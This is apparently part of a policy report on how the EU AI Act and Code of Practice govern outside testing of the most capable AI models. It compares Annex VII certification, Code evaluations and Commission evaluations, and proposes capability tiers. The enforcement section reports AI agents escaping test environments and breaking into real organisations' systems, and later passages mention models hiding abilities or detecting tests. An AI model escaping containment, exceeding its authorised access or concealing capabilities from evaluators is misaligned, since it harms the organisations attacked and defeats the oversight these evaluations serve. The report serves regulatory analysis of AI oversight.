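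Unannounced checks would be easier for many AI systems than for implants. The equivalent of PIP's fraud would be to get one model certified and then serve customers a cheaper one. A notified body could detect this by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating some of its tests without warning. If the provider used the cheaper model on one day in ten, tests on 22 randomly chosen days would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one of those days. The tests would have to tell the two models apart, and the account would have to look like any other customer's.

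## Independent testing of the most capable models by the AI Office and outside evaluators

A notified body must certify the helpline assistant that reads callers' emotions before its provider can sell it, but the leading model inside it doesn't need a certificate. A company that develops a general-purpose model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks. It then decides for itself whether to release the model. Outsiders may test the model under a voluntary code that most leading Western developers have signed. The Commission has also had the power to test it since August 2026, but neither kind of test leads to a certificate.

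### The duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives providers of these models four duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice mainly covers these duties.

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.
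- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attacks.

None of these duties mentions an outside evaluator. Recital 114 refers to independent external testing, but only "as appropriate" and as an alternative to internal testing. However, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act requires providers of very capable models to have external experts test them.

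Her reading fits companies that have signed the Code, since they have promised to use outside evaluators. Against a company that hasn't signed, the Commission would have to argue that state-of-the-art evaluation now includes outside testing. That argument is plausible when most competitors have committed to outside testing, but a provider could reply that the legislators could have made it compulsory and instead mentioned it only in a recital.

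New models must already comply with Article 55. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### What the Code requires of outside evaluators

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes external evaluation the default. A signatory must carry out a full assessment of systemic risk before it puts a model on the market, and both its own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model as part of that assessment.

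An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The definition doesn't prohibit payment. A large testing firm could accept a fee from OpenAI without depending on it, but a five-person laboratory with no other customers probably could not.

Evaluators must also have significant expertise in the risk being tested, experience of testing models, and suitable information security. The Code's indicative qualifications for evaluation teams include having a relevant doctorate, having designed a widely used test, or having worked in the field for three years. No accreditation body or public authority checks these qualifications in advance, so the company decides whether an evaluator is qualified.

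The Code allows two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use it, the company must show that:

- it doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk
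- no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards would materially increase the risk

The reference model must either predate the Code's publication in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment. In the second case, the AI Office must have received the company's report on the model but need not have approved it. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

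A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model could qualify under this exception, while a new model that is clearly better at cyber attacks than its predecessor could not, at least for that risk. The exception therefore concentrates outside testing on models that may be more dangerous than earlier ones. But it depends on the benchmarks, because if a company's tests miss a new ability, the model looks similar to its predecessor and may be exempted from the outside test that could have found that ability.

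The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It may then continue without one but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it also gives a company that would rather avoid outside testing a reason to set demanding qualifications or offer unattractive terms.

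### Access and time under the Code

An evaluator who can only type prompts into a finished product will see many refusals and little of what lies behind them. Samwald and colleagues therefore require companies to provide adequate access, which may include:

- activations, the intermediate values a model computes while it processes a prompt
- gradients, which show how small changes to the parameters would change the model's output
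- logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible next token
- the model's written reasoning
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that developers have not trained to refuse requests

The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies the list, so an evaluator has no automatic right to any item on it. A company may also limit access for security reasons, since there are more ways to steal a model when more people have access to its internals. Evaluators should also receive the information they need, including relevant training data and earlier test results.

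For most risks and methods, the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for designing, debugging and running the tests and analysing the results. If a company first spends 20 business days on a public call for evaluators, the search and the tests together take about eight weeks, not counting contracts and background checks. A developer with three months between releases, like Moonshot, would have to start the search soon after its previous release.

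A company may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, the company could learn the test questions and train the next version on them.

The evaluators' findings do not bind the company. If the evaluators conclude that a model could help novices carry out serious cyber attacks, the company must take that evidence into account, but it still decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself.

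### Who has signed, and what that proves

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The AI company xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. Many of the companies on it have no model with systemic risk, so the rules on external evaluators affect only a few of them.

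CSET writes that following the Code gives companies a "presumption of conformity", but only harmonised standards do that. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in another way. Signatories can therefore use a recognised method to show compliance, but the AI Office can still find that they broke the law.

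A company that hasn't signed the Code of Practice has the same duties under Article 55 and must tell the AI Office how it intends to meet them, according to the European Commission's guidance for providers. It could propose internal testing alone, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether that is enough for the model.

### When the Commission may test a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board of member state representatives. The Office may check whether the provider is complying with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

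On the first ground, the AI Office must first request information from the provider under Article 91, and it can test the model only if the answers leave compliance in doubt. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such a request is legally binding and that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. The second ground has no such condition, so a credible warning about a model could lead straight to a test. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards, but doesn't have to.

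Article 92 allows the AI Office to test models on either ground but does not require it to, so the Office could let every new model onto the market untested and still comply.

### The access the Commission may demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

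When the Commission requests access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and may extend to:

- programming interfaces and the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- internal access, up to every level the provider gives its own employees
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model

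The provider may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which matters when a test needs millions of tokens and ordinary customers face usage limits.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging of the testers' activity. This goes further than the Code, which only bars a company from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Switching off logging protects the test questions from leaking into training data and makes it harder for the provider to guess what the Commission suspects. It also makes it harder for the provider to detect theft or misuse. The regulation limits the power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

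These rules give testers much broader access than Annex VII, which allows access to the parameters only as a last resort. A Commission evaluator who suspected that a model was hiding an ability could ask for the weights at the start, if access to them was appropriate to the evaluation. The evaluator could then train a copy of the model on relevant material and check whether the ability appeared.

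Until August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had produced no agreement. At that point, only the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. The new regulation removes the legal obstacle to such testing, but the Commission still needs people who can do it.

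### How the Commission chooses its experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing on its behalf. Under the regulation, it can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list of suitable candidates, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. The panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, so the Commission could start a test without first running a competition.

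To judge an expert's independence, the European Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any previous appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider, including the one under examination, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

The look-back doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Suppose an evaluation firm tested a model for OpenAI in March and the Commission wants it to examine an Anthropic model in September. The Commission must take the OpenAI contract into account, but may appoint the firm if it considers the firm independent. A strict ban would have excluded many people with recent experience of leading models, since evaluators get access to those models mainly through developers. The flexible rule keeps them eligible but makes the Commission's decisions less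 predictable.

Each expert must also declare interests and maintain adequate security throughout the appointment. The provider can object with reasons, and the Commission may end the appointment if the provider's evidence clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. But the provider can't choose or veto the expert, whereas under Annex VII it selects its own notified body.

### What can follow from a test

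*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a provider for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Another paragraph lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and authorised representatives. It doesn't mention Article 55, which sets the duties specific to the most capable models. To enforce those duties, the Commission must rely on fines, market restrictions or mitigation measures. It can request mitigation only after an evaluation, so if it never tested models, it would give up one of its main tools for making them safer.

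These requests can be backed by fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and prima facie evidence that the provider has infringed the Act. If a provider had complied with the Act and its model still proved dangerous, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead, which lets it request a restriction where "necessary and appropriate".

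A provider might challenge an interim order in court. Articles 92 and 93 don't mention interim measures, and the Commission added them in a regulation meant to settle the details of evaluations and fines. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to request a restriction or withdrawal, so the order only brings forward a step the legislators foresaw. But a court might not accept that an order is equivalent to a request.

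### The first months of enforcement

By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had confirmed only requests for information and had announced no evaluation under Article 92 or formal proceedings. It calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues aren't enough.

The Commission used those powers within a month of receiving them. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some requests concerned training data and copyright. Others dealt with safety, security, monitoring after release and external evaluation, according to Mondaq. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, which relays a Euractiv report, adds that the Commission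 asked about the access companies gave their external evaluators.

Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes both cases.

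On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. An outside evaluator who depends on a company's records would have the same problem.

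The Commission may next open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected this to happen in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers.

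Any case would have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

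The Commission's position covers escapes only after the damage has begun. Requiring a certificate before sale would also come too late, because the models attacked other organisations while their developers were still testing them. The Code comes closer to solving this problem, since its signatories promise to assess risks continuously during development, with lighter tests at points such as when training reaches a given amount of compute.

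### How this compares with Annex VII

The three procedures differ in nearly every respect that matters to an assessor.

| | Annex VII | External evaluation under the Code | Commission evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before sale, with later audits | Before release, and when the provider repeats its full risk assessment | No fixed date |
| Trigger | The system's use, and sometimes its reliance on standards | A model with systemic risk, unless an exception applies | Doubt about compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
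| Access | Documents, data and tests; parameters as a last resort | Adequate access, which may include the model's internals | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to the weights and employee-level access |
| Payer | The provider | The provider supplies the resources | The Commission engages the experts; the regulation sets no fee for the provider |
| Independence | No ties to the provider or its competitors | No dependence on the provider | The Commission weighs ties to any provider |
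| Criterion | The essential requirements | The provider's own criteria for acceptable risk | The provider's legal duties, or systemic risk at EU level |
| Result | A certificate or a refusal | Evidence for the provider's decision | Findings that may lead to mitigation, restrictions or fines |

Annex VII guarantees that somebody examines the system before it goes on sale, but it gives that person limited access and largely leaves out the model's dangerous abilities. A Commission evaluation offers the best access and the most independent choice of tester, but it may never happen. Only the Code's evaluations both take place before release and focus on dangerous abilities, but they also leave the company with the most control, since it selects the evaluator and sets the standard.

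A module for the most capable systems could combine the Code's timing with the Commission's powers of access. It would also need a criterion for dangerous abilities written by someone other than the provider, which none of these procedures yet supplies.

The EU is unusual in having binding rules on model evaluation. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. None of those outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost all the evaluation bodies they found lack the power to act on their results. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos while the Commission had no access to it. In early December 2026, the EU had stronger legal powers but had not announced a test that used them.

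### What voluntary testing shows

Companies also give outside evaluators access when no law requires it. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026), METR used internal data from Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research.

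To reach this result, METR had to compare models over time and work out what had caused the change, which requires the company's internal records. A notified body testing one finished model could not have done this. Access to weights and source code would not be enough either, so the Commission would probably have to combine a test under Article 92 with information requests to answer the same question.

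The assessment also shows the value of a second opinion. In a separate review the same month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic had given access to an evaluator that was willing to contradict it publicly, which is some evidence that voluntary testing can be independent.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up their own research. This concern is serious because, if the evidence explains how AI makes research faster, competitors could copy the methods, and publication would increase the risk that METR was assessing. But because of the redactions, readers cannot check METR's main conclusion and have to trust its judgement and its freedom to state what it found.

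A public authority could reduce this problem by reading the full version in confidence. Signatories of the Code already give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks, and the Act requires officials and appointed experts to protect business secrets. A similar rule for external evaluations would let the authority check an outside evaluator's work without revealing the methods to competitors. Anthropic's agreement with METR doesn't create such a rule, and another company could decline to take part.

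Outside testing carries its own risks. Schwab and colleagues report that, across ten evaluation runs, the UK institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also included independent evaluators among the organisations that had lost control of agents. An evaluator who removes a model's safeguards to see what it can do needs a test environment at least as secure as the developer's. The Code and the Commission's regulation both require evaluators to have information security measures, but these incidents suggest that containing the model deserves as much attention as protecting confidential information.

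### The case for mandatory outside assessment

While the Code was still in draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that outside assessment should be compulsory before release. Their paper, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, published with the European think tank Interface, called for assessors to review the provider's risk management as well as test the model.

They first point to conflicts of interest. A company that wants to sell a model gains from a favourable result, and testers of general-purpose models have wide discretion over the method, so a biased tester has many ways to get that result. They compare this with students writing and marking their own exams. They add that the EU already requires outside assessment wherever risks are high, for products such as syringes and boilers, and requires annual external audits of very large online platforms.

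Soder and Oueslati are right that EU legislators often distrust self-assessment when a failure could kill people, and the dangers from the most capable models are at least as great. But the comparison with other products is too sweeping, since some custom-made medical devices don't need outside assessment and providers of AI for hiring or law enforcement mostly assess themselves.

They also expect economic benefits. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a leading model usually has to accept the developer's terms. An independent assessment would give all such customers reliable information, including small providers that can't find out how their supplier's model was tested, and it would cost little compared with training the model. But it works only if customers can see the results, and the METR case shows how much of the evidence a developer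 may want to withhold.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry statement in the German parliament's lobby register, called many of the drafts' commitments for models with systemic risk too prescriptive and warned that they would fix fast-changing safety practices in place. It also opposed requiring providers to prove compliance proactively, because of the administrative burden. The warning about fixing practices in place is a good objection to a rule that prescribes particular tests, but a weaker one to a rule that requires an independent team to choose and run the tests, since the team can change its methods as the science develops.

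Other objections are harder to answer. There may be too few qualified evaluators, and a compulsory test gives whoever performs it power over the release date. Wider access also creates more opportunities for theft, a concern journalists raised when OpenAI offered its cyber model to the Commission. Soder and Oueslati proposed exempting companies that couldn't find a qualified assessor after searching for four weeks, and creating demand to attract new assessors. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and governments to fund them or build their own testing capacity.

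The final Code includes an exception that closely matches the one they proposed, including the example of a call open for 20 business days. It has no accreditation scheme, and it has each company do the yearly review of its own safety framework. Outsiders must therefore test the model in most cases, but no outsider has to check whether the company followed its own safety procedures.

### How much assurance a test gives

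Calling a test "independent" reveals little about how much the tester could see. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by distinguishing levels of assurance. In a limited review, the auditor reports only that nothing suggested a serious error. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are correct in all important respects. Neither the Code nor the Commission's regulation grades evaluations this way. The following levels illustrate how a law could do so.

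| Level | What the evaluator has | What a clean result would support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public product, with its safeguards on | Skilled users found no way to obtain dangerous help from the product |
| 2 | A version without refusals, its written reasoning and at least 20 business days | A skilled team could not bring out the ability with prompts and tools |
| 3 | The weights, the means to train the model further, and relevant training data | Further training within a set budget did not bring out the ability either |
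| 4 | Level 3, plus internal records, staff interviews and repeat visits | The company's account of the model and its safety work was also accurate |

The levels differ in cost and security risk as well as in strength. Level 1 would be enough to check whether a known way around a model's safeguards still works. Level 3 would be the sensible minimum for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because anyone will then be able to train it further. Level 4 suits questions about a company's conduct, such as whether it reported every escape from a test environment.

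The level would describe the evidence, not the evaluator's status. An evaluation by the Commission through an ordinary interface could give less assurance than one by a private evaluator with access to the weights. A published report would also need to distinguish what the evaluator saw from what readers can verify. METR saw evidence that most readers of its report on Anthropic cannot see, so the report gives them less assurance than METR had.

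## The case for and against modules graded by capability

In late November 2023, EU legislators still had twelve topics to settle before they could finish the AI Act, including how to treat general-purpose AI. Several proposals would have sorted AI by capability in more detail than the adopted law does. The objections to those proposals apply equally to conformity modules graded by capability.

### The tiers proposed in 2023

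*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint from the non-profit The Future Society, proposed three tiers. The lowest covered generative AI systems, which more than 400 companies provided at the time. The middle tier covered general-purpose models, with about 14 providers, and the highest covered cutting-edge models, with about 10. Six companies appeared in both model tiers, so the rules for models would have covered about 18 developers. Cutting-edge models would have had to meet every requirement, and the others only some. The Future Society separated the tiers by how general a model's capabilities were, and accepted training compute as a stand-in until better measures existed.

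Parliament initially wanted to regulate foundation models, a common name then for general-purpose models, before anyone built them into a system. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and would have let the Commission adjust those rules later. The Council's Presidency combined the two positions in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note to the member states eight days before the next round of talks.

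| Subject | Presidency compromise, November 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Apparently enough by itself to bring a model into the class | One of several criteria for designation |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
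| General-purpose systems that employers and others could use directly for a high-risk purpose | Provider must name the high-risk uses and meet adapted requirements | No separate test; intended purpose decides |

The last row of the table came closest to a capability test for systems. If employers could use an assistant to rank applicants, its provider would have had to say so in the instructions and meet adapted requirements, even if it never advertised the assistant for hiring. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines reach a similar result through the system's intended purpose, but a provider can avoid that result by consistently excluding hiring uses.

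The lower compute threshold brought more models into the class with systemic risk. But neither text subdivided that class or required a conformity assessment, and both let providers use a code of practice to show compliance.

Google opposed the tiers in a lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, with a separate code of practice for the most advanced models. It also asked for the removal of a proposed tier for widely used systems, which it thought would overlap with the other categories. If legislators insisted on an extra tier, Google preferred to base it on tests of a model's output, which it compared to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting how the factory built it.

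Google favoured performance tests partly because they take account of safeguards. A model that refuses to help with a cyber attack would do well on such a test even if it had the knowledge to carry one out. This is a sensible way to judge a product as sold, but a capability tier must be based on results with the safeguards off, because users may find a way around them.

### The argument in four premises

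The case for grading modules by capability rests on four premises:

1. A product should face closer scrutiny the more severe and the less predictable the harm it could cause.
2. Greater capability makes an AI system's possible harm more severe and less predictable, whatever purpose its provider declares.
3. Testers can measure capability well enough to sort systems into tiers.
4. Outside assessors find dangers that providers miss or withhold.

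Without the last premise, the argument would support more work for the provider at the higher tiers but no role for outsiders.

EU product law already reflects much of the first premise. Jacobs and colleagues note that the rules for medical devices account for how invasive a device is and whether its materials may be toxic, and that the rules for boats vary the procedure with the size of the craft. An inspector can measure a boat without knowing where it will sail, so there is some precedent for grading by a property of the product itself.

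Predictability plays a smaller part in these laws. The Cyber Resilience Act comes close to using it, since a password manager needs a notified body when no agreed technical solution exists. Jacobs and colleagues point to a principle in EN ISO/IEC 17000, the standard that defines the vocabulary of conformity assessment. The principle links the need for repeated checks to circumstances such as whether the product changes over time. AI models change often, which supports closer and more frequent scrutiny. Under the Commission's rule of choosing the least onerous suitable module, each extra check would still need justification.

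### Capability, use and safeguards

Google mainly objected that harm depends on how people use a model and on the safeguards around it. Google's paper compared two models trained with the same amount of compute, one with careful data work and continuous safety testing and the other without. Google added that a less capable model can be more dangerous than a more capable one if someone uses it in a sensitive role or releases it in a form that lets users remove its safety filters.

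A simple calculation shows how capability and safeguards interact. The expected number of successful attacks is:

attempts × share that gets past the safeguards × chance that the model succeeds

In a hypothetical example, people make 10,000 attempts a year to use a model for a cyber attack, and the safeguards stop 99% of them.

| Chance that the model succeeds | Successful attacks with safeguards | Successful attacks if users remove the safeguards |
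|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 5,000 |

Successful attacks would fall back to one a year only if the more capable model's safeguards stopped 99.98% of attempts. Google is therefore right that capability alone does not determine the harm, but capability does determine how good the safeguards must be and how much damage follows if they fail. Both are reasons to check a more capable model's safeguards more closely.

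Google's paper accepts part of this. It argues against a threshold based on the number of users, stating that it is "the a priori presence of harmful capabilities that drive risks". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules, similarly warns that increasingly capable systems are showing abilities that raise concerns about cyber attacks, biological misuse and autonomy.

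The premise is weaker for harm that comes from bad decisions. A more capable model may read CVs more accurately than a simple program and so treat fewer applicants unfairly. It may also be more predictable on ordinary tasks, even though nobody can list everything it could do with a web browser and access to a company's servers. High capability is therefore a good reason to check a system for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't reliably show whether a hiring tool discriminates.

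A capability tier could determine only who examines a model and how thoroughly, leaving the assessor to judge whether the model is dangerous, given its safeguards and planned uses. A highly capable model with excellent safeguards could pass a strict assessment, just as a well-made respirator does.

### Lines that age

Any boundary between tiers may soon be out of date. In November 2023, negotiators considered a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. Definitions in words go out of date too. The Future of Life Institute (2025) proposed risk tiers based on how far a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. It put OpenAI's GPT-3 in Tier 1, because it was very general but not very competent, and OpenAI's o3 in Tier 2, because it showed "human-level reasoning" and could answer questions at doctoral level. Many models now meet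 the description of o3, so it no longer separates the leading models from the rest.

Tests become outdated even faster. Legislators could limit the problem by defining tiers by outcomes, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Such a tier would remain usable even though its tests would need regular replacement.

EU product law already divides the work between legislation and standards in this way, but even the Commission's four-year target for new standards would be too slow for capability tests. According to The Brussels Times, the October 2026 proposal behind that target would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official system, and let other standards organisations contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised. An AI testing institute could then supply a method much sooner than a European standards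 committee.

The Commission could also write the tests itself as common specifications, though legislators have been cautious about this power. In June 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to extend it to more product laws. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission may act without first asking the standards bodies, but only as a last resort, and that the power lasts 48 months. A similar limit for AI would allow time for several generations of tests.

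Coarse tiers based on outcomes therefore seem workable, provided that test results expire and doubtful cases go to the higher tier. Fine distinctions, such as ten grades of hacking ability, would require more precision than the tests can provide.

### Scarce assessors, delay and cost

METR found that Anthropic had understated how much its own research had accelerated, which is good evidence that outsiders can correct a provider. But METR is a single well-qualified evaluator that had unusually good access, so its success doesn't show that an average notified body would do the same. In the PIP scandal, an outside assessor missed a fraud for years.

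In a 2023 paper, Google doubted that there were enough qualified outside testers. It also worried that one tester might learn the secrets of several competitors, and called compulsory outside testing of every model disproportionate. Google has since signed the Code of Practice, which includes a commitment to external evaluation, so it evidently considers some outside testing workable.

The number of assessors needed depends mostly on how many models are in the top tier. If an evaluation takes five people 20 business days, the minimum period in the Code, it requires 100 person-days. The table assumes one person works 220 days a year.

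| Who needs the evaluation | Evaluations a year | Full-time testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers with four releases each | 40 | about 18 |
| 100 developers with four releases each | 400 | about 182 |
| 400 providers of AI systems with one release each | 400 | about 182 |

The figures of 10 and 400 come from The Future Society's 2023 counts, and the other inputs are assumptions. The estimate leaves out audits, management and security. For comparison, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. A public body of that size could test the models of ten developers but not those of a hundred, even if it could recruit people with the right skills.

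Proposals in the United States limit the burden in the same way. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants independent assurance that developers meet federal safety standards, but only for "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers". Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint rely on prerequisites that OpenAI does not spell out. The EU has already had this problem, and the European Commission's omnibus proposal listed delays in designating assessment bodies among the difficulties that could jeopardise the Act. A law on capability tiers should therefore require an outside assessment only once somebody can carry it out.

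Delay matters more to leading developers than the fee. At an assumed €2,000 per person per day, the 100 person-days would cost €200,000, a small part of the budget for training a leading model. But a developer that releases a model every three months would spend almost a third of each cycle waiting for the result. Assessors could shorten the wait by testing a nearly finished version and then checking only what changed. A start-up might find the fee harder to pay, but if its model could break into a hospital's network, it would be as dangerous as a large company's. Public funding would therefore help small developers better than an exemption.

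An outside certificate could also make providers careless. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that the CE marking doesn't protect providers from product liability, so they would still have a financial reason to look for faults themselves.

### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder, devised for this report, illustrates how legislators could reuse existing modules for AI. It is not a legal proposal. For simplicity, its boundaries refer only to cyber attacks. A real ladder would also need boundaries for other dangers, such as biological weapons, and would place each system at the highest level it reached for any danger.

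| Tier | What the system can do | Procedure | What the outsider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no meaningful help with an attack | Internal control | Nothing |
| 2 | Helps novices use known attack tools | A1, supervised tests | Runs or oversees set tests on each released version |
| 3 | Finds new flaws in ordinary software | B with C2 | Examines a frozen version, then checks what customers receive |
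| 4 | Breaks into well-defended networks without human help | H1 plus tests by the assessor | Audits the company, examines the design and tests the model itself |

Each module would need changes. For software, A1's tests on every unit would mean tests on every released version. Legislators would also have to remove the in-house option from A1 and C2 if they wanted an outside body involved at these tiers.

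For module B, the provider would submit a version of the model with fixed parameters, instructions, tools and safeguards. The provider could keep developing the model, subject to B's usual rule on approval of changes. The notified body could use module C2's random checks to find out whether the provider still serves the certified version and whether small updates have added up to a large change.

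Module H1 needs the largest addition. Its design examination relies on the manufacturer's evidence, so a model that moved up from tier 3 to tier 4 could face less outside testing than before unless the assessor ran its own tests. The assessor would also need access to the weights, since the most capable models are the most likely to detect a test.

Before the assessment starts, someone must also decide which tier a system belongs to. A program that can only score CVs could go into tier 1 because of its design. A system built on a model with systemic risk could start in tier 3 and move down or up if tests justified it.

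Finally, the assessor needs a requirement to assess against. Articles 9 to 15 cover high-risk systems, and Article 55 places duties on the provider of a model but sets no standard that the model must meet. A system does not breach either set of rules merely by being able to find software flaws. Legislators could require, for example, that a skilled team with a set budget be unable to get past the safeguards on a dangerous ability. Without such a requirement, the graded modules would prescribe careful examinations that no system could fail.

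### Treating each trained model as a single unit

Module G suits one-off goods, such as a machine built for a single customer. A leading AI model resembles these goods in that its developer trains it once, at great expense, and the next model may behave quite differently. Because the module lets the notified body choose suitable tests where no standard exists, it could also apply to AI before the standards are ready.

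The comparison with a large machine no longer holds when the provider changes the product. A machine may run for years with only repairs, but an AI provider can change the instructions, tools or parameters every week. If a provider released a new version each month and each one counted as a new unit, the notified body would have to carry out twelve full examinations a year. If only the original model counted, most of what customers used would never have been examined. Module G also doesn't include a company audit, which would be a further weakness with so many updates.

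Module G would suit open-weight models better. The developer can't correct them once they are public, so a thorough examination before release, including tests after further training, is more useful than supervising the developer afterwards. For models that stay on the provider's servers, module H1 or modules B and C2 together fit better.

### Three systems on the ladder

Three systems illustrate the differences between use and capability: a small program that ranks CVs, a leading assistant that its provider offers for hiring, and an agent that writes and deploys software without close supervision. The tiers are based on the assumption that the assistant can find new software flaws and that the agent can break into well-defended networks.

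| System | Procedure under the AI Act | Procedure under the ladder alone |
|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | Internal control (Annex VI) | Internal control |
| Assistant offered for hiring | Internal control (Annex VI) | B with C2 |
| Software agent with no listed use | None | H1 plus tests by the assessor |

The CV ranker gets the same procedure under the AI Act and the ladder only by coincidence. The Act requires its provider to assess it because it affects people's chances of getting a job, while the ladder puts it in tier 1, along with a recipe app, because it can't do much. If the law graded systems by capability instead of use, it would have to burden the recipe app or stop giving the CV ranker special attention.

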